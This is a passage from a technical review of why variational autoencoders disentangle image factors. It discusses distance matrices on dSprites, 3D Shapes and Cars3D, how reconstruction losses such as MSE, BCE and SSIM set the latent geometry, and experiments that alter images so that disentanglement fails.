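If VAEs arrange their codes by perceived distance, distances between codes in a trained model should follow distances between images, even where the image distances don't match the factor distances. Michlo and colleagues checked this with distance matrices, which compare images that differ in a single factor.

### Distances along one factor

In dSprites, for example, fixing the shape, rotation and position leaves six images that differ only in scale, and the distances between them form a 6 by 6 table. There is one such table for each of the 122,880 combinations of the other factors, and the distance matrix for scale is their entry-by-entry average. Michlo and colleagues computed two matrices for every factor, one with the ground-truth distance and one with the MSE.

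Within one factor, the ground-truth distance is the number of steps between two values, so it grows steadily away from the matrix's diagonal. Perceived distances often grow with it, but less regularly. In dSprites, they level off once a shape no longer overlaps its old position. The hues in 3D Shapes go round the colour wheel, so the last hue is next to the first. The squared differences from red for pure colours, with each channel between 0 and 1, are as follows.

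| Steps from red | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared colour difference | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.64 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.36 |

A VAE that reproduced these distances would arrange the hues in a ring. A ring needs two coordinates, as with rotation, so matching the perceived distances works against giving hue a single coordinate of its own.

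Cars3D has a more serious mismatch. Azimuth is also circular, and the numbering of the car models need not reflect how similar the cars look. Michlo and colleagues say the perceived distances on this dataset give an incorrect ordering, and suggest this may explain why VAEs generally disentangle it less well than the other benchmarks.

Cars3D is a useful test because its perceived distances differ from its ground-truth distances, so a model's latent distances cannot match both. Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE on it and computed three more matrices for each factor: Euclidean distances between the latent means, KL divergences between the posteriors, and MSEs between the reconstructions. All three resembled the perceived distances between the original images, even where those differed from the ground truth.

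The match between reconstructions is unsurprising, since good copies of the images should have similar distances. The latent means and posteriors are more informative. However, Michlo and colleagues present the matrices as pictures, without a correlation coefficient. An untrained encoder would also have been a useful baseline, because even random networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

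A better control comes from XYSquares, the dataset on which every move of a square gives the same MSE between the two images. Michlo and colleagues trained one β-VAE on it with ordinary MSE and another with the added blur, then computed the same matrices. Each model's latent distances resembled the distances under its training loss. Both models were trained on the same images, so the difference in latent distances must come from the loss.

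### Average distances and the order of learning

Michlo and colleagues also reduced each factor's matrix to one number, the average perceived distance between two images that differ only in that factor. They sampled 50,000 pairs per factor and, for comparison, random pairs in which any factor could differ.

| Dataset | Factor that differs | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | y position | 0.0584 |
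| | x position | 0.0559 |
| | Scale | 0.0250 |
| | Shape | 0.0214 |
| | Rotation | 0.0172 |
| | Any (random pairs) | 0.0754 |
| 3D Shapes | Wall hue | 0.1122 |
| | Floor hue | 0.1086 |
| | Object hue | 0.0416 |
| | Shape | 0.0207 |
| | Scale | 0.0182 |
| | Orientation | 0.0116 |
| | Any (random pairs) | 0.2432 |

Michlo and colleagues predict that a VAE will learn the factors with the largest average distances first, because encoding those factors removes the most error. Their predicted order for dSprites matches Burgess and colleagues' capacity experiment, in which the model learned the two positions first, then scale, then shape and finally rotation. For 3D Shapes, they predict that the VAE will learn the colours of the room first and the object's orientation last, but they compare their ranking with a training experiment only for dSprites.

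The agreement does not favour their explanation over the bottleneck theory. The average squared distance between two values of a factor is proportional to the pixel variance that the factor causes while the others stay fixed. Burgess and colleagues also rank factors by their effect on the reconstruction loss, so the two explanations predict nearly the same order.

The averages still show what a loss emphasises. In Small NORB, images that differ only in lighting have an average MSE of 0.0531, just below the 0.0535 for random pairs. Images that differ only in toy category average 0.0113. A VAE with little capacity would therefore use most of it to encode the lighting, regardless of what a person considers important in the picture.

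Random pairs are further apart than pairs along a factor, and Michlo and colleagues take this to suggest that the factors correspond to axes that minimise the reconstruction loss. This is weak evidence, because holding the other factors fixed cannot raise the average squared distance, apart from a small correction for leaving out pairs of identical images. The same pattern also holds for XYSquares, which VAEs fail to disentangle.

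### How a loss sets the geometry of the code

For small changes, one can work out exactly how the loss measures distance. Let $\delta$ be a small change to an image $x$. To second order, the loss between the two versions is

$$D(x, x + \delta) \approx D(x, x) + \delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$ is a local metric: it determines how much each kind of change counts. For the summed squared error, $G$ is the identity matrix, and every pixel counts equally. Averaging over $N$ pixel values divides it by $N$. For BCE, $G$ is diagonal, and the entry for pixel $i$ is

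$$G_{ii} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{x_i} + \frac{1}{1 - x_i}\right) = \frac{1}{2x_i(1 - x_i)}$$

This weight is 2 for a mid-grey pixel with $x_i = 0.5$ and about 50 for a nearly black one with $x_i = 0.01$. The same small error in brightness therefore adds about 25 times as much to the loss in the dark pixel. On colour images, which images are close can depend on whether BCE or MSE is used.

The weight is infinite for pixel values of exactly 0 or 1, and every pixel in dSprites has one of these values. The BCE between two different dSprites images is also infinite, unless the software caps the logarithm. With a cap, each differing pixel adds the same constant, so the BCE is proportional to the number of differing pixels, as is the squared error. This supports Michlo and colleagues' expectation that the two losses behave alike, at least for black and white images.

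The decoder carries this metric back to the latent space. A small change $dz$ in the code changes the image by $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the decoder Jacobian, and the loss between the two decoded images is

$$dz^\top\big(J^\top G J\big)\,dz$$

The matrix $J^\top G J$ plays the role of $J^\top J$, but with the lengths and angles of the columns of $J$ measured by the loss. Suppose that, measured this way, two columns are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 1. Steps of 0.1 along the two coordinates are equally long in the latent space, but they change the image by squared errors of $16 \times 0.01 = 0.16$ and 0.01. Ordinary latent distances match the loss in every direction only if $J^\top G J$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

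### The VAE as a rescaled isometric embedding

A map that preserves distances is called isometric. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, argue that a trained VAE contains such a map once one rescales each latent coordinate. The scale comes from the noise. For an active coordinate $j$ with column $c_j$, the part of the loss that depends on the noise level is approximately

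$$\sigma_j^2\,c_j^\top G\,c_j - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\sigma_j^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error that the noise causes, and the second comes from the KL term. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma_j^2\,c_j^\top G\,c_j = \beta/2$, so every active coordinate adds the same amount of error. Nakagawa and colleagues combine this with orthogonality, which they derive for any loss with a local metric, and obtain

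$$\frac{2\sigma_j^2}{\beta}\,c_j^\top G\,c_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j = k\\ 0 & \text{if } j \neq k\end{cases}$$

We now replace each $\mu_j$ with a coordinate $y_j$ that changes by $\sqrt{\beta/2}/\sigma_j$ per unit of $\mu_j$. Equal steps in $y$ increase the loss equally in every direction, and the encoder's noise has variance $\beta/2$ in every coordinate.

This result also explains why Michlo and colleagues' matrices of KL divergences should resemble the perceived distances. If two nearby images have the same noise levels, the KL divergence between their posteriors is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\Delta\mu_j)^2/\sigma_j^2$. Substituting the noise levels above gives the perceived distance between the decoded images, divided by $\beta$. With columns of length 4 and 1 and $\beta = 0.08$, the noise variances are 0.0025 and 0.04. The two steps of 0.1 then have KL divergences of 2 and 0.125,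 the same 16 to 1 ratio as their errors. The Euclidean distance between the means is 0.1 for both steps because it doesn't depend on the noise levels.

The derivation requires a diagonal posterior, images that vary smoothly, and a $\beta/2$ much smaller than the variance of the data, so that the noise is small and the reconstructions are accurate. Rescaling each coordinate separately works across the whole dataset only if $\sigma_j$ depends on coordinate $j$ alone. Otherwise, the distance between two codes in $y$ would depend on the route between them. Allen's definition of disentanglement includes much the same requirement for the length of each column.

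Curvature is another limit, because flattening a curved surface of images distorts some distances, just as flattening a globe into a map does. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that a VAE with a large $\beta$ tolerates enough of this distortion to capture global features, while one with a small $\beta$ captures only fragments.

They measured $(2/\beta)\,\sigma_j^2\,c_j^\top G\,c_j$ in trained models, which should equal 1 for every active coordinate if the theory is correct. Their synthetic dataset had 50,000 points in 16 dimensions, generated from three independent variables that each moved the data along its own direction. For the face photographs in CelebA, they used structural similarity (SSIM), a loss that compares small windows of two images.

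| Data | Loss | Measured value (theory: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Squared error | 0.965, 0.925 and 0.972 |
| CelebA | SSIM | 1.83 on average over 26 active coordinates |
| CelebA | SSIM, with separate terms for the clean reconstruction and the noise | 0.92 on average |
| Handwritten digits | BCE | Close to 1, except in the weakest coordinates |

The values for CelebA under the ordinary loss are well above 1 but nearly constant (standard deviation 0.13), so the rescaled code still has roughly the same scale in every coordinate.

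These measurements test the lengths of the columns but not the angles between them. The balance $\sigma_j^2\,c_j^\top G\,c_j = \beta/2$ comes from choosing the best noise level for each coordinate, so it would hold even if the columns were not perpendicular. The synthetic data give some indirect evidence about the angles. The variances of the three variables were in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, and the averages of $1/\sigma_j^2$ were in the ratio 1 : 4.4 : 17.7. If the coordinates had mixed the variables, these averages would have been more similar.

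Kato, Zhou and colleagues had already built an autoencoder that is isometric without rescaling (*Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space*, 2019). It adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate and learns the distribution of the codes, whereas a VAE has a fixed prior and adjusts its noise. They proved that $J^\top G J$ becomes a multiple of the identity matrix when reconstructions are accurate.

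Their test on CelebA covers angles as well as lengths. They took two small steps in random directions from a random image's code, then compared the dot product of the steps with the dot product of the resulting changes in the image, using the metric of the loss. The two dot products had a correlation of 0.97 in their model but only about 0.7 in a β-VAE with the same network design and similar reconstruction quality. The results were similar for MSE and SSIM.

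A β-VAE's raw latent distances therefore track perceived distances imperfectly, even between very similar images. Unequal column lengths would produce this result, as Nakagawa and colleagues' theory predicts, but so would non-perpendicular columns. Repeating the test on the same β-VAE after rescaling its coordinates would distinguish between these explanations.

### When distances add up across factors

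Even perfect isometry does not determine a code's axes. If $J^\top G J = kI$ for some constant $k$, the condition still holds after the code is rotated by $R$, because $R^\top(kI)R = kI$. In Kato and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, the axes must therefore come from the learned distribution of the codes, which treats the coordinates as independent.

Distances do contain information about the directions of the factors, though. Let $t_k$ be the rate at which the image changes with factor $v_k$. If several factors change by small amounts $dv_k$, the perceived distance is

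$$\Big(\sum_k dv_k\,t_k\Big)^{\!\top} G\,\Big(\sum_k dv_k\,t_k\Big) = \sum_k dv_k^2\;t_k^\top G\,t_k + 2\sum_{k<l} dv_k\,dv_l\;t_k^\top G\,t_l$$

The first sum adds up the squared distances from changing each factor separately. The total equals that sum only if the second sum is zero. For this to hold for every combination of small changes, it must hold when only two factors $k$ and $l$ change, which requires $t_k^\top G\,t_l = 0$. Small squared distances therefore add up across factors exactly when the factors change the image in perpendicular directions, as measured by the loss.

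The ground-truth distance is defined as a sum across factors, so perceived distances can match it beyond a single factor only if they also add up, at least approximately. If they match well for every combination of factors in a dataset, then locally the factors change the image in nearly perpendicular directions, which is the geometric property that Rolínek and colleagues' theory relies on. This helps to explain why the two theories favour the same datasets.

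Perpendicular directions alone do not fix the latent axes, so a VAE also relies on the factors having unequal effects on the image.

### Two factors of nearly equal strength

The table of average distances shows where those effects are too similar to help. For a linear decoder with perpendicular columns, each average would be the squared length of a column, up to a common constant. If we treat the averages this way, rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees gives both columns the mean of the two squared lengths. The lowest possible error caused by noise then rises by a factor equal to the arithmetic mean of the squared lengths divided by their geometric mean.

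| Pair of factors | Ratio of average distances | Extra noise-induced error after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| y and x position (dSprites) | 1.04 | 0.02% |
| Wall and floor hue (3D Shapes) | 1.03 | 0.01% |
| y position and scale (dSprites) | 2.34 | 9% |
| y position and rotation (dSprites) | 3.40 | 19% |

VAE training clearly favors separating position from rotation, but it barely favors horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones. The difference between x and y corresponds to a stretch of about 2 percent. In Rolínek and colleagues' linear experiment, even a 20 percent stretch only partly aligned the axes.

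Even that difference may not be real. In their text, Michlo and colleagues give approximate averages of 0.058 for x and 0.057 for y, which reverses the order in the table. The true values should be nearly equal, because rotating every dSprites image by 90 degrees would swap x and y while leaving the collection of shapes almost unchanged.

Allen's proof that the factors are identifiable excludes points where two singular values of the Jacobian are equal. At such points, any rotation within the plane spanned by the two corresponding singular vectors is equally valid. A tiny difference between the values restores uniqueness in theory, but it gives training only a very weak signal for choosing among the rotations.

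Individual images can still favour particular axes. An upright square, 8 pixels wide, has a squared error of 16 if it moves one pixel right, 16 if it moves one pixel down and 30 if it does both, so the errors nearly add up. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, the error is about 23 whether it moves one pixel right or one pixel right and one down, because the diagonal move slides it along two of its own edges. For this tilted square, the errors add up along the diagonals instead. dSprites contains squares at many angles, and these effects largely cancel when averaged over all of them, so they do not explain the horizontal and vertical axes of Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE.

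### Agreement across the whole dataset

A distance matrix for one factor cannot show whether distances are comparable between factors, and in 3D Shapes they are not. If the wall's pixels scale like the pure colours above, one step in wall hue produces an average MSE of about 0.025. This is about twice the average MSE between two different orientations, which are typically five steps apart. The perceived distances could therefore increase in the right order along both factors and still rank many pairs of images differently from the ground truth.

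The latent means weight the factors differently again, because the prior encourages every active coordinate to have a variance near 1, however strongly that coordinate affects the image. If wall hue and orientation each had a coordinate, they would spread over similar latent ranges, although the average perceived distance is ten times as large for wall hue. Across factors, Euclidean distances in the latent space of a well-disentangled VAE can therefore be closer to the ground-truth distances than to the perceived ones. Along a single factor, perceived distances can still determine the order of the codes.

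We can also use Michlo and colleagues' averages to check whether distances add up over large changes. Two random images share the value of a factor with $f$ values with probability $1/f$, so each factor should contribute its average multiplied by $1 - 1/f$. The table compares the sum of these contributions with the measured average for random pairs.

| Dataset | Sum over factors | Random pairs | Ratio |
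|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.278 | 0.243 | 1.14 |
| XYSquares | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| dSprites | 0.163 | 0.075 | 2.16 |

The two numbers would be equal if each image were a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. The factors would not have to act in perpendicular directions, because the cross terms cancel on average when the factors are independent. 3D Shapes comes fairly close to this, since the wall and the floor occupy different pixels. In dSprites, the factors interact strongly. Once a shape has moved sideways far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, also moving it up or down adds nothing to the error.

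dSprites therefore has distances that are informative over short ranges but do not combine across the dataset as the ground-truth distances do. This matters less for a VAE than it might seem, because the noise mostly confuses images with nearby codes. It does mean that a high correlation along each factor separately would overstate how well pixel distances represent the factors as a whole.

Michlo's dissertation, *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, introduces scores that measure whether a representation captures the factors in its distances. It then uses supervised metric learning to improve those scores by training a network to produce suitable distances between examples. This supervision is an important difference from an ordinary VAE, which has to learn its distances from the images and the loss.

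Michlo's software library includes a metric that measures the two kinds of agreement separately, according to release notes republished by the package-security company Safety. One part measures whether the codes along a single factor lie in a straight line and in the right order. Another compares the ordering of randomly sampled codes with the ground-truth factors. A good result on either part would not show that each factor had its own coordinate, because a line of codes can be straight and correctly ordered while running diagonally across the latent axes.

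## When the images change slightly and the factors do not

Zietlow and colleagues tried to stop VAEs from disentangling by altering only the images. The changes were so slight that a person can still identify every factor, and the pixel-wise loss, diagonal posterior, prior and factor values stayed the same. Every VAE they tested had a lower average MIG on the altered images, and the β-VAE scored about as low as a plain autoencoder.

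### Principal directions in small neighbourhoods

Zietlow and colleagues hypothesise that VAEs disentangle the benchmarks because, within small neighbourhoods of similar images, the principal directions happen to point along the factors. They illustrated this with a cloud of points made up of small clusters, whose principal directions differed from those of the whole cloud. A linear VAE aligned its coordinates with the principal directions of the whole cloud, as PCA would, but a nonlinear VAE aligned them with those of the clusters. If images behave the same way, changing the fine structure of a dataset should turn a VAE's axes, even if the large-scale variation stays mostly the same.

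### A pattern that makes the entangled code cheaper

Disentanglement scores vary widely between random seeds. Zietlow and colleagues took this as a sign that entangled and disentangled codes are competing solutions to the same optimisation problem, and tried to change which one training reaches. They trained a β-VAE several times on the original images and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG.

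They then froze both encoders and went on feeding them the original images, so the codes could not change. A separate network $m$ received the factor values $w$ of each image $x$ and drew a faint pattern to add to it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,m(w), \qquad |m_i(w)| \le 1 \text{ for every pixel } i$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to a pixel, $\varepsilon$, was 0.1 for dSprites and 0.175 for 3D Shapes. Two decoders, one for each code, learned to reconstruct the altered image $x'$ from the code of the original. Meanwhile, the pattern network learned to minimise

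$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{\text{entangled}}(x') - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{\text{disentangled}}(x')$$

This favors patterns that the decoder can predict well from the entangled code and badly from the disentangled one. Both codes were good enough to reconstruct the original images, but they distributed their noise differently. Suppose a disentangled code stores factors $a$ and $b$ with noise variances of 0.01 and 0.25, and an entangled code stores the mixture $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ in one coordinate with a noise variance of 0.01. If the pattern depends on that mixture, the entangled code gives the mixture with an error variance of 0.01. The disentangled code must combine a precise coordinate with an imprecise one, so its error variance is $(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13$.

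The pattern network reduced all the factor values to a single number and drew the pattern from it. Two images with the same number received the same pattern, however much their factor values differed. Because the pattern depended only on the existing factors, it changed the images without adding a new factor to the dataset. On 3D Shapes, the method worked better with four entangled and four disentangled models than with one of each.

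After training the pattern network, Zietlow and colleagues applied it to the whole dataset and trained new models from scratch on the result. They also made a control dataset by adding noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel.

### Which methods failed

They tested β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SlowVAE. Klindt and colleagues designed SlowVAE for successive images in which most factors barely change. If its assumptions about how factors change over time hold, the factors are provably identifiable.

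The comparison also included permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method by Hyvärinen and Morioka. It learns a code by distinguishing real sequences from ones shuffled in time, so it needs neither a decoder nor a reconstruction loss. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, pattern | dSprites, noise | 3D Shapes, original | 3D Shapes, pattern | 3D Shapes, noise |
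|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
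| PCL | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

A plain autoencoder scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original 3D Shapes.

On 3D Shapes, the pattern cut the scores of all four VAEs by more than half, while noise of the same maximum size did not lower them. The structure of the change must therefore matter, not just its presence.

dSprites is less clear. Noise alone took the β-VAE more than half of the way down to its score with the pattern, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the pattern. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary little, so the noise hides weaker factors such as rotation.

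The losses are smaller on other metrics. On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43 with the pattern and to 0.56 with noise. On dSprites, it fell from 0.11 to 0.08, well within the variation between seeds. SlowVAE's score on Kim and Mnih's metric stayed at 0.77 on dSprites. The pattern clearly harmed the codes on 3D Shapes, but a near-zero MIG there does not mean that each coordinate mixed all the factors equally.

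PCL's scores stayed steady, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered images. SlowVAE was vulnerable even though it also uses the order of images in time, so that information cannot be what protected PCL. But PCL has neither a reconstruction loss nor a diagonal posterior, so its success does not show which of the two made the VAEs vulnerable.

### Stronger regularisation and the discarded runs

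The pattern might have lowered scores only because it made the usual settings unsuitable. To check, Zietlow and colleagues varied each method's main regularisation setting on 3D Shapes, with ten runs per value. Scores mostly stayed low, although they recovered somewhat under much stronger regularisation.

They found that the recovery began only when models started to switch off too many coordinates, and they left such runs out of the plotted results. They counted a coordinate as active if its average noise variance was below 0.8, and discarded any run with fewer active coordinates than the dataset had factors. Every model had exactly as many coordinates as factors, so a single inactive coordinate excluded a run.

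This rule is reasonable if the goal is to recover every factor, since a model with too few coordinates cannot give each factor its own. But it narrows the claim of robustness. A model that ignored one of the six factors in 3D Shapes and separated the other five perfectly would have a MIG of 5/6, or about 0.83, which is higher than the β-VAE's average on the original images.

The timing of the recovery also suggests how strong the pattern was, since stronger regularisation removes the weakest directions first, at least in a linear VAE. If the pattern stopped mattering at about the point where the models began to lose factors, it was probably about as strong as the weakest factors.

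### The competing code keeps the circle of hues

Zietlow and colleagues also looked at how entangled β-VAEs encoded the original 3D Shapes dataset. In the four examples they show, two coordinates together held wall hue and orientation, with hue as the angle around the origin and orientation as the distance from it. In the four disentangled examples, each factor had its own coordinate.

The entangled arrangement makes sense because perceived distance places the hues in a ring. The entangled code preserves the distances between hues better than the disentangled one, which has to cut the ring open to fit hue on one coordinate. But with only six coordinates for six factors, a model that uses two for the ring has to fit another factor into the same pair.

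This counts against the view that VAEs disentangle because they reproduce pixel-wise distances, since here the entangled code reproduces those distances more faithfully. The evidence is limited, because Zietlow and colleagues chose the pair of coordinates by hand and did not show whether models trained on the altered images learned the same arrangement. Giving every model more coordinates would show how much the shortage contributes.

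### Suitable images are necessary

On 3D Shapes, the same β-VAE objective produced an average MIG of 0.60 on one version of the images and 0.09 on another with the same factors. A pixel-wise loss, a diagonal posterior and a KL term therefore produce disentanglement only when the images suit them. Michlo and colleagues and Zietlow and colleagues agree on this, but they describe the match between images and objective differently.

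When Simon and colleagues left the images unchanged and replaced the diagonal posterior with a flow, their β-VAE's MIG fell close to the level that the pattern produced. Removing either the suitable images or the diagonal noise thus lowers the score to about that of a plain autoencoder. However, the sizes of the two drops are not comparable, because Simon and colleagues' β-VAE started from less than half the score that Zietlow and colleagues reported.

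The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems draws a stronger conclusion in the research summary on its *representation learning* page: "VAEs solely rely on the consistency of local structures in the datasets". If that were right, disentanglement would depend on the fine structure around each image, not on the overall distances between images. The experiment supports this only if the pattern left those distances roughly intact.

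### Small to the eye, but not to the loss

A change of 0.1 per pixel looks faint, but squared error adds it up over the whole image. The mean squared difference between an original and its altered version can reach $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on dSprites and $0.175^2 \approx 0.031$ on 3D Shapes. According to Michlo and colleagues' measurements, the dSprites maximum is more than half the average distance between images that differ only in rotation, and the 3D Shapes maximum exceeds the corresponding averages for orientation, scale and shape.

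The alteration affects a VAE through the distances between altered images, and its effect on those distances differs between datasets. Zietlow and colleagues reflected any pixel value below 0 or above 1 back into that range. Every dSprites pixel starts at exactly 0 or 1, so an altered black pixel lies between 0 and 0.1 and an altered white pixel lies between 0.9 and 1. The pattern can therefore add at most 0.01 to the distance between two images.

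In 3D Shapes, a pixel of intermediate brightness can go up by 0.175 in one image and down by 0.175 in another. If that happened at every pixel, it would add a squared difference of $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$, more than the average distance between two wall hues. The actual patterns were surely weaker, but Zietlow and colleagues did not publish the distances between images before and after the change.

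The noise control does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because both predict that noise should do little harm and that a structured pattern could do a lot. On 3D Shapes, independent noise adds up to $2\varepsilon^2/3 \approx 0.020$ to the expected distance between any two images, which is large compared with the effect of the weaker factors. But it adds nearly the same amount to every pair, so it hardly changes which images are closest. It also spreads its variance evenly over all directions in pixel space, so it does not change the principal directions.

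One can still ask whether a pattern could turn the axes without disturbing the distances much. Suppose that two factors change the image in perpendicular directions, with squared strengths $A$ and $B$, where $A > B$. Add a pattern that depends on an equal mixture of the two factors, changes the image in a third perpendicular direction and has squared strength $p$. The principal directions then turn by an angle $\varphi$ given by

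$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{p}{A - B}$$

The angle depends on how $p$ compares with the difference between the factors, which can be much smaller than either factor. The table uses Michlo and colleagues' averages as rough values for $A$ and $B$, and sets $p$ to 0.005.

| Pair of factors | Increase in squared distance along the mixture | Turn of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and floor hue (3D Shapes) | 5% | 27° |
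| Scale and orientation (3D Shapes) | 34% | 19° |
| y position and scale (dSprites) | 12% | 4° |

For wall and floor hue, a pattern that barely affects the distances can turn the axes more than halfway to 45 degrees, where the two factors are completely mixed. This is the kind of effect Zietlow and colleagues had in mind. For scale and orientation, even a smaller turn requires a substantial change in the distances, so an experimenter could not attribute the damage to direction alone.

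A pattern can also vary quickly as the factors change. If it runs through its full range twice as often, its slope doubles and its local squared strength $p$ quadruples, but the greatest distance it can add stays the same. Limiting the change per pixel therefore does not limit how much a pattern can alter the local principal directions. This makes the local explanation more plausible, but a quickly varying pattern also changes the distances between close neighbours, which are the images a VAE's noise is most likely to confuse.

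The inference that local structure matters more than overall distance is reasonable, but this experiment does not establish it. The inference is also a weaker objection to Michlo and colleagues than it may seem, because their mechanism depends mainly on distances between images with overlapping codes.

### Perturbing the angles directly

Reizinger and colleagues changed the geometry of their data in a more controlled way. They generated points from three independent factors using a smooth, angle-preserving mapping, so changing each factor moved a point in a direction perpendicular to the others. They then applied a volume-preserving linear map that made these directions less perpendicular, and repeated this with 100 seeds. The further the linear map's columns were from perpendicular, the less the VAE's coordinates correlated with the true factors.

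A linear map multiplies all distances along any one straight line by the same number, so nearby points along a single factor keep roughly the same order even when the angles between factors change a lot. A loss of order along each factor is therefore unlikely to explain this result, which makes it better evidence than the drop on 3D Shapes that local directions matter.

The experiment still does not completely isolate the effect of direction, because stretching the data also changes how far apart points are across factors, and therefore which points the noise makes hard to tell apart. The data were also much simpler than images, with only three observed numbers per point.

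A cleaner version of Zietlow and colleagues' test would train the pattern network with an added penalty for changing the distances between images, then check whether disentanglement still collapsed.

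## Other losses and natural images

The evidence about other reconstruction losses is mostly indirect, because researchers have rarely changed a VAE's loss, kept everything else fixed and measured the effect on disentanglement. The clearest comparison of this kind is still the one that used a blurred loss on XYSquares, a set of synthetic images whose factors are all positions. Michlo and colleagues expected BCE to behave much like MSE but did not train models with BCE to check. Most work on other losses aims for sharper pictures and uses photographs of faces, for which nobody has a complete list of factors.

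### What each loss makes large or small

| Loss | What it compares | Changes it makes large | Changes it makes small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Each pixel value separately | Large or high-contrast areas that move or change colour | Small objects and fine detail |
| BCE | Each pixel value separately, with more weight near black and white | As for MSE, plus faint changes in very dark or very bright areas | Small objects, and changes among mid-greys |
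| Structural similarity | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Displaced edges and textures, even faint ones | Even changes in brightness |
| Deep features | The responses of a trained network | Whatever the network responds to strongly | Whatever the network ignores |

If two matching windows have means $m_x$ and $m_y$, variances $v_x$ and $v_y$, and covariance $v_{xy}$, their structural similarity (SSIM) is

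$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2m_x m_y + k_1}{m_x^2 + m_y^2 + k_1}\cdot\frac{2v_{xy} + k_2}{v_x + v_y + k_2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. Identical windows score 1, so $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{SSIM})$ can serve as a loss.

Suppose a window contains fine stripes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01 per pixel. Shifting the stripes by the width of one stripe swaps light and dark, which gives the same error. With the usual constants, the SSIM loss is about 0.008 for the brighter stripes and 0.85 for the shifted ones. Lighting dominates the pixel distances in Small NORB, but it would presumably affect a VAE trained with SSIM much less. However, the windows are only a few pixels wide, so SSIM could order the positions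 in XYSquares only over short distances.

*Theoretical Insights into the Use of Structural Similarity Index In Generative Models* (2020) proposes SSIM as a VAE's reconstruction term because squared error poorly measures how good an image looks. *Learning Controllable Disentangled Representations with Decorrelation Regularization* (2019) adds a multi-scale version of SSIM to the MSE loss of a disentanglement model to reduce blur. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) uses SSIM to evaluate reconstructions but not to train the model. All three use SSIM to improve or measure image quality, and they leave open how it affects disentanglement.

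### Deep features

A deep-feature loss, also called a perceptual loss, passes the image and its reconstruction through a network trained for another task and compares the network's internal activations. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) used VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs. They objected to pixel-wise losses because shifting an image by a few pixels can produce a large loss while hardly changing how the image looks.

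"Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder" compares three VAEs trained on the face photographs in CelebA, one with a pixel-wise loss and two with losses computed on features from different depths of VGG-19. The pixel-wise model produced blurry faces. The model trained with shallower features kept the original colours and drew clearer eyes and teeth. The model trained with deeper features drew more realistic hair but sometimes changed the colours. The choice of layers can therefore affect how well a VAE preserves colour.

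Hou and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict 40 facial attributes, such as glasses or a smile, from the codes. Average accuracy was 86.95 percent with the shallower features and 88.73 percent with the deeper ones. They gave no figure for the pixel-wise VAE, so it is unclear from these results whether the new loss improved the code. The results are also weak evidence about disentanglement, because a linear classifier can combine all 100 latent coordinates.

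VGG-19 learned its features from labelled photographs, so a VAE trained this way is not fully unsupervised. This fits Michlo and colleagues' view that better disentanglement will require researchers to adjust perceived distances to the task.

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that learned a visual code without labels before it learned to act. Some of the experiments used DeepMind Lab, a 3D game in which the agent collected small objects in coloured rooms. With a pixel-wise loss, the β needed to disentangle the scenes was so high that the objects disappeared from the reconstructions. The researchers instead computed the loss on features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to clean up corrupted images, which they trained on scenes from the same game. Separate latent coordinates then controlled properties of the room and of the objects.

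The new loss was not enough by itself to produce disentanglement. When the same model was trained with a lower β, single coordinates changed the room and the objects together. The feature loss seems to have kept information about the objects in the code at a β high enough for disentanglement. The paper does not report disentanglement scores for the two losses, so it is unknown how much of the separation came from changing the loss.

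### The same amount of information, with different noise

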